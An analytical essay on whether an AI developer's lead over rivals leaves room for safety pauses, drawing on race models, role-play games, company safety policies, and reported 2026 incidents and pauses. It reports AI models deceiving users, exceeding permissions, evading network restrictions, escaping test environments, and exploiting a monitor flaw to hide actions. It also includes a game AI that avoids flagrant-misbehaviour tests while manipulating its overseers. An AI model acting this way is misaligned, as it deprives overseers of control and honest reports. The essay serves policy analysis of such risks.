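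The finding about people with little chance of winning explains why developers who are behind might gamble. A football team that is a goal down near the end of a match sends its defenders forward, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one. An AI developer is in the same position only if it thinks a rival's victory would be about as bad as a disaster.

The finding about prizes applies to leaders as well, so two companies that both believe the winner takes everything should accept more risk than two that expect to share a market. Spreading that belief could therefore make a race more dangerous, whatever the size of the lead.

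### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing games add much of what the experiment leaves out, including governments, spies, treaties and the chance to talk to a rival. The longest-running series on AI races is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players represent countries such as the United States and China, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version of the game, aimed at people who worked on AI strategy and policy or wanted to. Its designers had held 30 events by the end of 2019. Over a later four-year period, facilitators ran 43 games lasting almost 200 hours in total, an average of about four and a half hours each.

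According to the facilitators, races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and good outcomes depended heavily on cooperation between countries. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction of a game. These observations support the general worry about racing and suggest that rivals who can talk to each other will often try to make a deal. They provide little evidence about the effect of the lead's size, since a game in which two sides race and it ends badly could have gone the same way with a lead of two months or nine.

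The facilitators are also summarising games they ran themselves. They saw far more play than anybody else, but they had taught the players the rules, decided which unusual moves would succeed, and often had views about AI policy before they started. The designers of the early version hoped it would educate players and "promote shared visions for beneficial AI", as well as reveal plausible futures. A game meant to teach players that cooperation is important will probably give them opportunities to reach that conclusion.

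The designers argue that role-play has a good record of forecasting and teaching in business, medicine and politics, but that record may not carry over to superintelligence. A hospital team that rehearses an emergency can compare the rehearsal with real emergencies, and an experienced doctor can point out anything unrealistic. Nobody has lived through an intelligence explosion, so neither the players nor the facilitators can tell when a game is unrealistic.

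### The exercises run for *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project runs its own role-playing exercise. About 25 games informed its *AI 2027* scenario, and the group offers on its *About Us* page to run the exercise for others. A directory entry from SHRM, an American association for human-resources professionals, gives a total of more than 200 participants, including experts and policymakers.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes an afternoon role-playing game with about a dozen people who had experience in fields such as AI and national security. They played the US president, his chief of staff and others, with one person representing everybody who works on AI safety. Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler rolled dice to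 determine the AI's values, which put its own survival above humanity's good if it had to choose.

Two other games are known only from one player's account. In one, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had the worried and competent government, while the American companies and most of the others behaved as the organisers expect them to, and the AIs won easily.

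The player attributes the difference to bargaining power, since the United States had more computing power and international influence. In the first game, the Americans proposed the deal. If talks failed, they could fall back on winning the race and accepting some risk of an AI takeover, so China was happy to accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. China could not persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support a counterproposal, because those partners were afraid to oppose the United States. In the second game, China could lead in safety and put all its resources into catching up in computing power, and still have nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about takeover risk.

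If this is right, the leader's attitude matters much more than the follower's. A careful follower cannot stop a leader determined to continue, but a leader with a large advantage in computing power can get the follower to be careful too. That would cast doubt on the usual American argument that the United States can't pause because China wouldn't. It would also mean that a narrower lead might have helped in the second game, since a stronger China would have had more bargaining power.

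But two games are not enough to establish any of this. The organisers decided which government would be careful, so the games explore what such a government could achieve but don't show whether any government would be careful. Chance also decides part of what the AI wants, so one group may play badly and still win because it drew a fairly harmless AI, while another may make sensible choices and lose. In the game where China was careful, play began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Kokotajlo thought China could have done better by pushing for a deal sooner and more boldly.

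The games are better at revealing moves that the formal models leave out. In the second game, somebody destroyed data centres with conventional missiles. Chip production in Taiwan became even more valuable, because each month's output was now a larger share of the world's remaining computing power. The AI gained influence largely by advising the humans, and it used their quarrels to get its way. American companies had tested it for misalignment, but mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which it avoided. A leading developer in that position would see no warning sign, and a lead of nine months instead of two would make no difference unless the developer used the time to create better tests.

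### What the rules decide in advance

A game's design can itself lead players to race or cooperate. *AI 2027* exercises, for instance, fix the speed of AI progress, so players can't find out whether a race would still seem urgent if progress were slower. Players also have only half an hour to cover several months of events, so they must decide in minutes what a real committee might debate for weeks. In that hurry, they may fall back on what they already believe about the United States and China.

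Scoring also strongly influences how players behave. One option in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a designer's notes on a large role-playing game, is to give every faction its own victory conditions, with everyone else losing if the AI achieves its aims. The designer expects players to keep the AI in check while looking for chances to sabotage one another. The other option is to have no victory conditions and see what happens, which the designer finds less satisfying but more "scientific". If players in the first version attacked each other's data centres, the scoring would explain the attacks as well as the closeness of the race would.

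Having someone play the AI probably makes the other players more cautious. They know that this person may be plotting against them, whereas OpenBrain's leaders had only ambiguous test results. Players also lose nothing real by pausing, while an executive might lose a job, a fortune and a place in history.

Early games informed the *AI 2027* scenario, and later games take their speed of progress from it, so a new group that ends up in much the same crisis has not independently confirmed the scenario.

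These problems would matter less if organisers ran the same game many times and changed only the lead. They could give half the groups a rival two months behind and the other half a rival nine months behind, then count how often the leader paused. Suppose leaders would pause in 30% of games with the short lead and 60% with the long one. To have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference, organisers would need about 42 games with each lead, or 84 in all. That is almost twice as many as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran in four years.

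## What developers and governments have done under competition

Executives at AI companies have had to make some of the same decisions as players in these games, but with their own jobs and money at stake. Two leading companies have also put in writing how their safety rules depend on what rivals do.

### Anthropic's "significant lead"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic used to promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, makes any promised delay depend on competitors.

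The new promises concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams. For now, Anthropic considers only AI research, and asks whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic (2026) clarified that this means overall progress in capability, not researchers' productivity. The calculation used for *AI 2027* assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms, so doubling the overall pace takes a progress multiplier of 3 on that half, since (3 + 1)/2 = 2. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches that level with Agent-2, months before it has to decide about Agent-4.

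| Anthropic's situation | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, while it still has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
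| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor cannot show that its model is safe | No promise to delay |

The last row is not in the policy but follows from the other rows. It also describes OpenBrain's situation in October 2027, when OpenBrain is using a misaligned model and DeepCent is two months behind. Anthropic has in effect adopted the two-month argument as a rule for when it may continue.

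Anthropic does not say how many months count as a significant lead. If the threshold were three months, a nine-month lead would commit it to a delay of up to six months, and a two-month lead would not commit it to any delay. The promise also requires clear evidence of the lead, which Anthropic might lack even if it were far ahead, because developers keep their best models private for months. The second promise no longer applies if even one close competitor lacks a strong safety case. If Anthropic had four close competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of making a strong safety case, there would be only a 41% chance that all four did.

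Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on the combined actions of all developers. It says that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

An Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the change defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee writes that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But Anthropic had let people believe that it was binding itself to pause even if other developers did not. Transformer headlined its coverage "The end of voluntary pauses".

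Anthropic's reasoning is stronger against a long pause than a short one. A company might well lose its influence if it stopped for a year, but probably not if it stopped for a month, and the policy doesn't commit Anthropic to either when a careless rival is close. The one internal check is that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, must both approve the decision to continue if the company relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous. In April, Anthropic made explicit that it can pause whenever it thinks it should, whether or not the policy requires it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has a section of commitments related to competitors.

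### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one requires. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

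This clause does not depend on the size of the lead. A rival two years behind could trigger it by releasing something dangerous, but a narrow lead alone would not.

The reasoning works better for misuse than for loss of control. Once a rival has released a model that helps amateurs build biological weapons, anyone who wants such help can already get it, so a second such model adds fairly little danger. But every developer that might lose control of its own system adds a separate chance of disaster. If OpenAI applies its third condition honestly, it should therefore be unable to cite a rival's carelessness as a reason to relax its protection against misalignment.

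Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause about rivals in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the whole document a weak commitment. Only the thresholds for hacking ability triggered safeguards against misalignment, and OpenAI had not worked out what it would do at the highest level, Critical. Sixteen months later, in August 2026, OpenAI found that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. It was rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's announcement that month did not invoke the clause, and the company tightened its requirements.

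### Early releases and late safety reports

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases". This is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure, but it is unclear which releases he meant. OpenAI launched o3-mini with a safety report on 31 January. Altman had said ten days before that post that the model would be out in a couple of weeks, so R1 can have made little difference to its date. On 2 February, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. It published the safety report 23 days later, but said it had done the testing before the launch. The documented lapse is the late report, and any link between the delay and DeepSeek is an inference.

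Employees gave a more worrying account of GPT-4o. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date chosen by its leaders, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The claim about shortened testing rests on what insiders told the newspaper, and the idea that OpenAI rushed because of Google's conference is a guess based on the dates.

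In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that one person had six months to test GPT-4, while some testers of o3 had less than a week. Its sources blamed the pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient. The Decoder noted these reports a few days later, when OpenAI updated its framework, and described a system of automated tests backed up by in-depth reviews. Automation could explain part of the change, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, but it is a poor substitute for people doing the slow work of looking for dangers nobody has thought of. The person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

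Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the earlier release had been experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one in August. Neither company said a rival had caused the delay. A company may publish late because it is hurrying, gives reports a low priority, or dislikes handing critics material on launch day.

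Insiders blamed competition in the two OpenAI cases with shorter tests. None of these cases shows that a company knew a model was dangerous and released it anyway because a rival was close. The committee in *AI 2027* comes close to doing this.

### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, with the leading American companies only months or weeks apart, several of them stopped work or held back a model.

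| Developer | Trigger | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | The attack on Hugging Face, and evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic, summer | Claude models' unauthorised actions during tests | Outside hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
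| OpenAI, September | A model in training got around its internet restrictions | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | No more than 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions and exceeded its permissions in tests | Public release of that model | For good |
| Anthropic, November | No particular incident | Initial training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

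OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company slowed its work after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work in which they could run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller-scale training continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability. OpenAI began releasing Astra, the delayed model, on 3 September.

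Anthropic first responded to OpenAI's pause by saying that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it disclosed a pause of its own. Claude models being tested without their normal restrictions on hacking had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. In one case, an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. By 1 September, Anthropic had resumed most of the work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

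OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model that should have been offline found a flaw in the network settings and consulted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. Its rules from August called for staff to pause activity within 30 minutes of the most serious alerts unless they could show that the alarm was false. If this was one of those alerts, OpenAI missed its own deadline by about two hours. Nothing suggests that it did so to save time in the race.

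OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. During the pause, its teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause produced useful safety work even though it lasted less than two weeks, but it was probably too short to find every flaw. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a review earlier in the year had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

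OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to OpenBrain's dilemma, because OpenAI gave up a better model over signs of misalignment. The model wrote better than its predecessor and needed less supervision on long tasks, but it was also more likely to deceive users about what it had done. It sometimes began work without permission or tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Part of the problem may have come from OpenAI's effort to stop the model from giving up on difficult tasks, since more persistent models are also more likely to push past limits.

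OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from customers but did not abandon it. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that the September pause in training did not affect Astra, and that OpenAI plans to use the model's base for further training and new GPT-6 models. By contrast, the safety team in the scenario *AI 2027* wants OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 altogether.

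According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January to improve security and alignment, and may extend the delay. The delay is unusual because no incident prompted it. Anthropic also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Its own policy would probably not have required either step, given how close its rivals are. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely, though he rejects stopping altogether.

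### What stopping cost

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was an estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by monitored models. Under Astral Codex Ten's rule for converting computing power into lead time, a company that needed 20% more computing power for all its work would lose one to two months of its lead. OpenAI's loss should be much smaller, because it does not monitor everything and much of its computing power goes to other work. Even so, continuous monitoring could eventually shorten its lead by more than a two-week pause would.

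In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman describe the September pause as a real competitive setback. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI's competitive position less than the headlines suggested. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna only the week before, and more models were on the way.

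Amodei calls Anthropic's six weeks substantial because, he says, American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China, and longer than the month that separated the release of the two best American models in July. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so losing six weeks now means losing about as much progress as 12 weeks brought then.

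Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a training delay over safety concerns, when the company had been on the stock market for 11 days, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's price is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that shareholders will force a company to hurry.

Its rivals didn't stop either. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. This fits Gan's model, in which the other companies slow down only a little when one holds back.

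Anthropic's rules on self-improvement give a rough idea of how much more a company will accept if its rivals have to do the same. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. Some of the difference may be a negotiating position, but a gap this large is what one would expect if competition were holding the company back.

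### When competition improves safety

Amodei also describes how rivalry can make companies more careful. Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. After a few have done so, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

He is describing his own company's success and gives no figures. But safety measures did spread in 2026. OpenAI built a system that alerts staff within 30 minutes and triggers a pause if they cannot resolve the alert in time. Anthropic built one that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and ends the task, according to Fortune (2026). Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Both companies had suffered embarrassing incidents, so they may have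 been solving the same problem rather than copying each other.

Amodei acknowledges that the leading company has the most influence over others' practices, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. A company that believes it gains this influence by leading has a safety argument for staying ahead, and therefore a reason to keep its pauses short.

### Safety at companies that are behind

The Future of Life Institute has independent experts grade AI companies on their safety practices. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek each got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. xAI and Meta, which were also behind the leaders, each got a D.

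The grades follow a company's position in the race more closely than its nationality. That fits the models in which followers are less careful than leaders, but there are other explanations. The three companies at the top have large safety teams. They also publish policies and test results more often, which the index rewards. Chinese companies work under binding government rules on AI, so they have less reason to write voluntary ones. The institute wants AI development to slow down, so it is not neutral, though outside reviewers assign the grades.

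Testing models directly provides evidence that does not depend on what companies publish. In September 2025, CAISI, a US government body, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. CAISI has an interest in American success, but bias is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. However, the test measured vulnerability to misuse, so it provides little evidence about whether the company would stop if it saw signs of misalignment. Safeguards also matter less in open-weight models like DeepSeek's, because users can remove them.

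DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 without a detailed safety evaluation. One appeared that September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on the model. More than a dozen Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, so these companies were already familiar with the idea of testing for serious dangers.

These assessments all predate Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and Chinese practice may have changed since. They also cannot separate the effect of being behind from that of having less money and fewer chips. A company with a sixteenth of its rivals' computing power might spend little on safety research even if it didn't want to catch up.

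### Washington refuses to brake

The American government has mostly encouraged speed. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump's party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, so DeepSeek's release of R1 on the same day cannot have been the reason.

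On 26 September 2026, while OpenAI's training was on hold, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

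Amodei welcomes the accord as a step similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. It could ease one source of pressure, because a company that trusts its rivals' auditors has less reason to assume that those rivals are cutting corners. OpenAI said on 30 November that it does not know what standards its rivals apply, which suggests that this trust is still missing. Because the accord sets no limit on speed, signing it would not have obliged OpenBrain to stop. An auditor might have backed the safety team's warning about Agent-4, but the committee could still have voted to continue.

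Some pressure to slow down has come from state and foreign governments. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without additional safeguards. In Australia, OpenAI apologised after its models accessed four government websites without permission, and one of its executives agreed to appear before a government committee. A company that sells in every state and around the world therefore has to consider more than Washington's position. Lawsuits and lost customers can make caution profitable even when the president wants companies to move faster.

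### When OpenAI was far ahead

If the two-month argument is right, a developer with a long lead will be more careful than one with a short lead. A proper test would compare the two at the same time, but in 2026 no American developer has a long lead over the others. The closest comparison is OpenAI in 2022 and 2023. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after spending about six months making it safer. American rivals took most of a year to match GPT-4, and Chinese developers overtook it 14 months after its release.

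GPT-4 was tested for longer than o3, which some testers reportedly had for only a week, but a narrower lead may not explain the difference. o3 was a smaller step from earlier models, and by 2025 OpenAI had automated many of its tests. It also had far more customers, and investors who expected regular releases. Any of these could have shortened testing even if the lead had not changed.

In 2022, OpenAI could not have known how long its lead would last. According to the New York Times, it rushed out ChatGPT, based on an older model, while it was still testing GPT-4, partly because its executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. In February 2023 Microsoft, its main investor, put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, where the chatbot threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him. Microsoft's chief executive said of Google that he wanted people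 to know "we made them dance". Microsoft had access to the best model in the world, and that model's lead proved to be long, but the company still rushed in search, where it was far behind Google.

The pauses of 2026 show that a developer in a close race can stop, which rules out the strongest version of the two-month argument. They are weaker evidence against the milder version, in which the lead limits how long a pause can last. OpenAI's two pauses in training each lasted less than a month. Only Anthropic's delay in November clearly tests that limit, and it is not over yet. No developer has stopped for the three months that OpenBrain needs to replace Agent-4.

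Almost all of the pauses also followed incidents that outsiders knew about or would soon learn of. A company that has just broken into someone else's computers faces lawsuits and angry officials, and might have paused however large its lead was. Agent-4's warning signs, by contrast, were private until a whistleblower leaked them. The public record is unlikely to include a company that saw similar signs, kept them secret and continued, so it may make developers look more careful than they are. Leaks have the opposite effect, because employees rarely tell reporters about tests that were given enough time.

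Evaluators inside the companies could collect better evidence by recording, for each new model, how long testing took, which warnings appeared, what the company did about them, and how far ahead it believed it was at the time. Records for a few dozen models from several companies would make it possible to check whether companies spent less time investigating the same kind of warning when they thought a rival was close.

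## What slowing down would cost the leader

The calculation for *AI 2027* subtracted a month from the lead for every month the leader spent on safety. That is right only if the follower keeps its full speed while the leader makes no progress. Chinese developers owe part of their speed to following American ones closely, so they would probably slow down too. In December 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China was about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this advantage. It concluded that the United States could slow down without an agreement with China, give up part of its lead, and probably stay ahead.

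### How drafting works

The best-documented channel is distillation, in which a developer prompts another company's model and trains its own on the answers. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had attributed over 16 million such exchanges to three Chinese companies, which used more than 24,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted over 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

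Distillation lets a follower train directly on solutions that the leader's models found by trial and error, without repeating the search. That search takes a lot of computing power. American developers now devote more than half of theirs to reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Bringing a large model up to the frontier takes far more data.

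The benefit also varies by skill. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation can help massively with skills for which a developer has no full training process of its own, but only a little with others. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese companies have gained the most from distillation in coding by AI agents, which accounted for roughly 13 million of the 16 million exchanges. Coding is also the skill that speeds up AI research the most.

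Followers gain in other ways too:

- They can use efficiency improvements that American companies have already tested, and so get more from the same chips.
- They can buy specialised data and training environments a few months after the leaders did, often much more cheaply.
- They can pick up ideas from published work, gossip and researchers who change jobs.
- They can steal trade secrets or model weights.

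Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps others do it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first one did. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public.

ChinaTalk treats access to American chips as a separate matter. A Chinese company that rents or smuggles chips could keep using them no matter how much American developers slowed down.

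### Where the estimate comes from

The 13 to 14 months are the measured gap of about seven months plus about six and a half for drafting. The second number comes from the Institute for Progress, which used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation recovers half of the 13-month lead the institute expects from America's 16-fold advantage in computing power. 80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which is the same claim in other units, since

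13 × log 4 / log 16 = 6.5 months.

ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more, because distillation is only one part of it.

The weakest part of this estimate is the conversion from computing power to months. Astral Codex Ten's rule predicts a lead of 14 to 29 months instead of 13, so drafting and other causes would have to account for anything from seven to 22 months. If serving customers cut the American advantage in computing power for research to eightfold, the predicted lead would be just under 10 months, and drafting might account for less than three. ChinaTalk adds two months for unreleased models, and if the true lead is therefore nine months, the 13-month prediction leaves only four for drafting.

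Chinese companies might also get more out of each chip through their own ingenuity. ChinaTalk doubts this, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and so should find more improvements. But more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, by one count of papers at a leading conference, and DeepSeek has found important ways to make models cheaper to run.

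Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, gives a lower estimate in the Hindustan Times article. He thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, so distillation would shorten the gap by a little under three to six months. A range of three to seven months for drafting seems reasonable, though both ends are quite uncertain.

### Six months without progress

Suppose all the leading American developers stop for six months when they are seven months ahead of Chinese developers. Their lead at the end of the pause depends on how fast the Chinese developers move during it.

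| Chinese speed during the six months | Lead if American development stops | Lead if development continues but releases stop |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 month | 7 months |
| Half speed | 4 months | 10 months |
| No progress | 7 months | 13 months |

The middle row uses the estimate that drafting recovers half the gap and assumes that this share stays constant. Without drafting, China would be 14 months behind, and drafting halves this to seven. If American developers stopped for six months, China would be eight months behind without drafting and four months behind with it. Chinese developers would therefore make three months of progress during the six-month stop, and the leader would lose half a month of its lead for each month it stopped.

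Chinese companies would probably slow down gradually. A developer that is seven months behind can still learn plenty from models that American companies have already released, so it might keep close to its full speed at first. It would slow more as it ran out of things to copy, but it would very likely still make some progress, since Chinese companies also do their own research. After six months, the American lead would most likely be between one and four months.

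That is a substantial loss, but it still leaves room for the three months that OpenBrain needed to replace Agent-4. To keep at least three months of its lead, the United States could stop for up to four months if the follower continued at full speed, or up to eight months if the follower moved at half speed.

These figures apply only if every leading American company stops. If only one stops, its American rivals could overtake it within weeks, and Chinese companies could still copy those rivals' models.

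A limit on computing power would reduce a developer's lead less than a complete stop would. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a developer that gives up half its chips loses much less than half its lead. On the Institute for Progress's scale, cutting the American advantage in computing power from 16-fold to eightfold would eventually shorten the American lead over China by about three months if China were not drafting, and would shorten the actual lead by less than two.

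A ban on using AI to automate AI research could shrink the lead more if only the leader obeyed it. If automation doubled the follower's speed while the leader did without it, the follower would catch up by one month every month, the same rate as if the leader had stopped completely and the follower had continued at its normal speed.

### Holding back releases

The last column of the table is so different because development continues in private during a delay. Chinese companies would have no new models to distil while American companies advanced for another six months, so the real gap would stay the same or grow. But outsiders would see only the released models, on which the lead would appear to shrink to one, four or seven months, and newspapers might report that China was catching up even if it was falling further behind.

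Delaying a model's release would cost American companies some revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese rivals. A delay also gives testers more time to find ways that criminals could misuse the model. But it does little to keep the company from losing control of a model it uses internally. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain was using Agent-4 for its own research, so a delay in selling it would not have made it any safer. A delay also doesn't stop spies from stealing a model before its release.

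In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan recalls that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI. The regulators were mainly worried about political content, and Sheehan thinks a model that could carry out serious cyberattacks might prompt them to act again. If they did, American companies would feel less pressure from Chinese releases, but Chinese companies too could keep developing models in private.

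### Cutting the rope

American developers are also trying to stop distillation directly. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that appear to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data collected by 90% to 99%. The measures may cost the company 5% to 7% of its revenue. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them, and ChinaTalk points out that customers can still see an agent's actions when its reasoning is hidden. A Chinese developer can still train on those actions and on the code the agent writes.

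Ending drafting would gradually increase the lead from seven months towards 14, but each month of pause would then shorten it by a whole month, because the follower would no longer depend on the leader. A six-month pause would take the lead from 14 months to eight, instead of from seven to four. If drafting always recovers half the gap, the follower would need 14 months to catch up in either case. Ending drafting would therefore leave the leader further ahead after a shorter pause, but would not let it pause for longer without losing its lead.

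The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but cannot overtake it. Some Chinese executives would agree. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought copying would make them hard to surpass. A developer that avoids distillation may fall behind for a while, but an American slowdown would hold it back less than it would a developer that copies.

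### Widening the lead first

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) proposes that the United States build a lead of 12 to 24 months. The paper argues that in a close race, companies would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic wants the government to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese use of data centres abroad, act against distillation and promote American AI exports. It also thinks safety talks with China would go best if the United States negotiated from a position of strength.

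Anthropic's target lead depends on stopping most distillation as well as closing China's routes to American chips. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power for AI through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips. If China lost both and replaced neither, the American advantage in computing power would rise from 16-fold to about 29-fold. On the Institute for Progress's scale, that corresponds to a lead of about 16 months without drafting, but only eight if drafting still recovered half of it.

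Widening the lead would also take time, because the largest Chinese companies have stockpiled chips and middlemen may find new places to rent them. If AI research speeds up sharply in the next year or two, the wider lead could come too late to give the leader time for safety work before the speedup.

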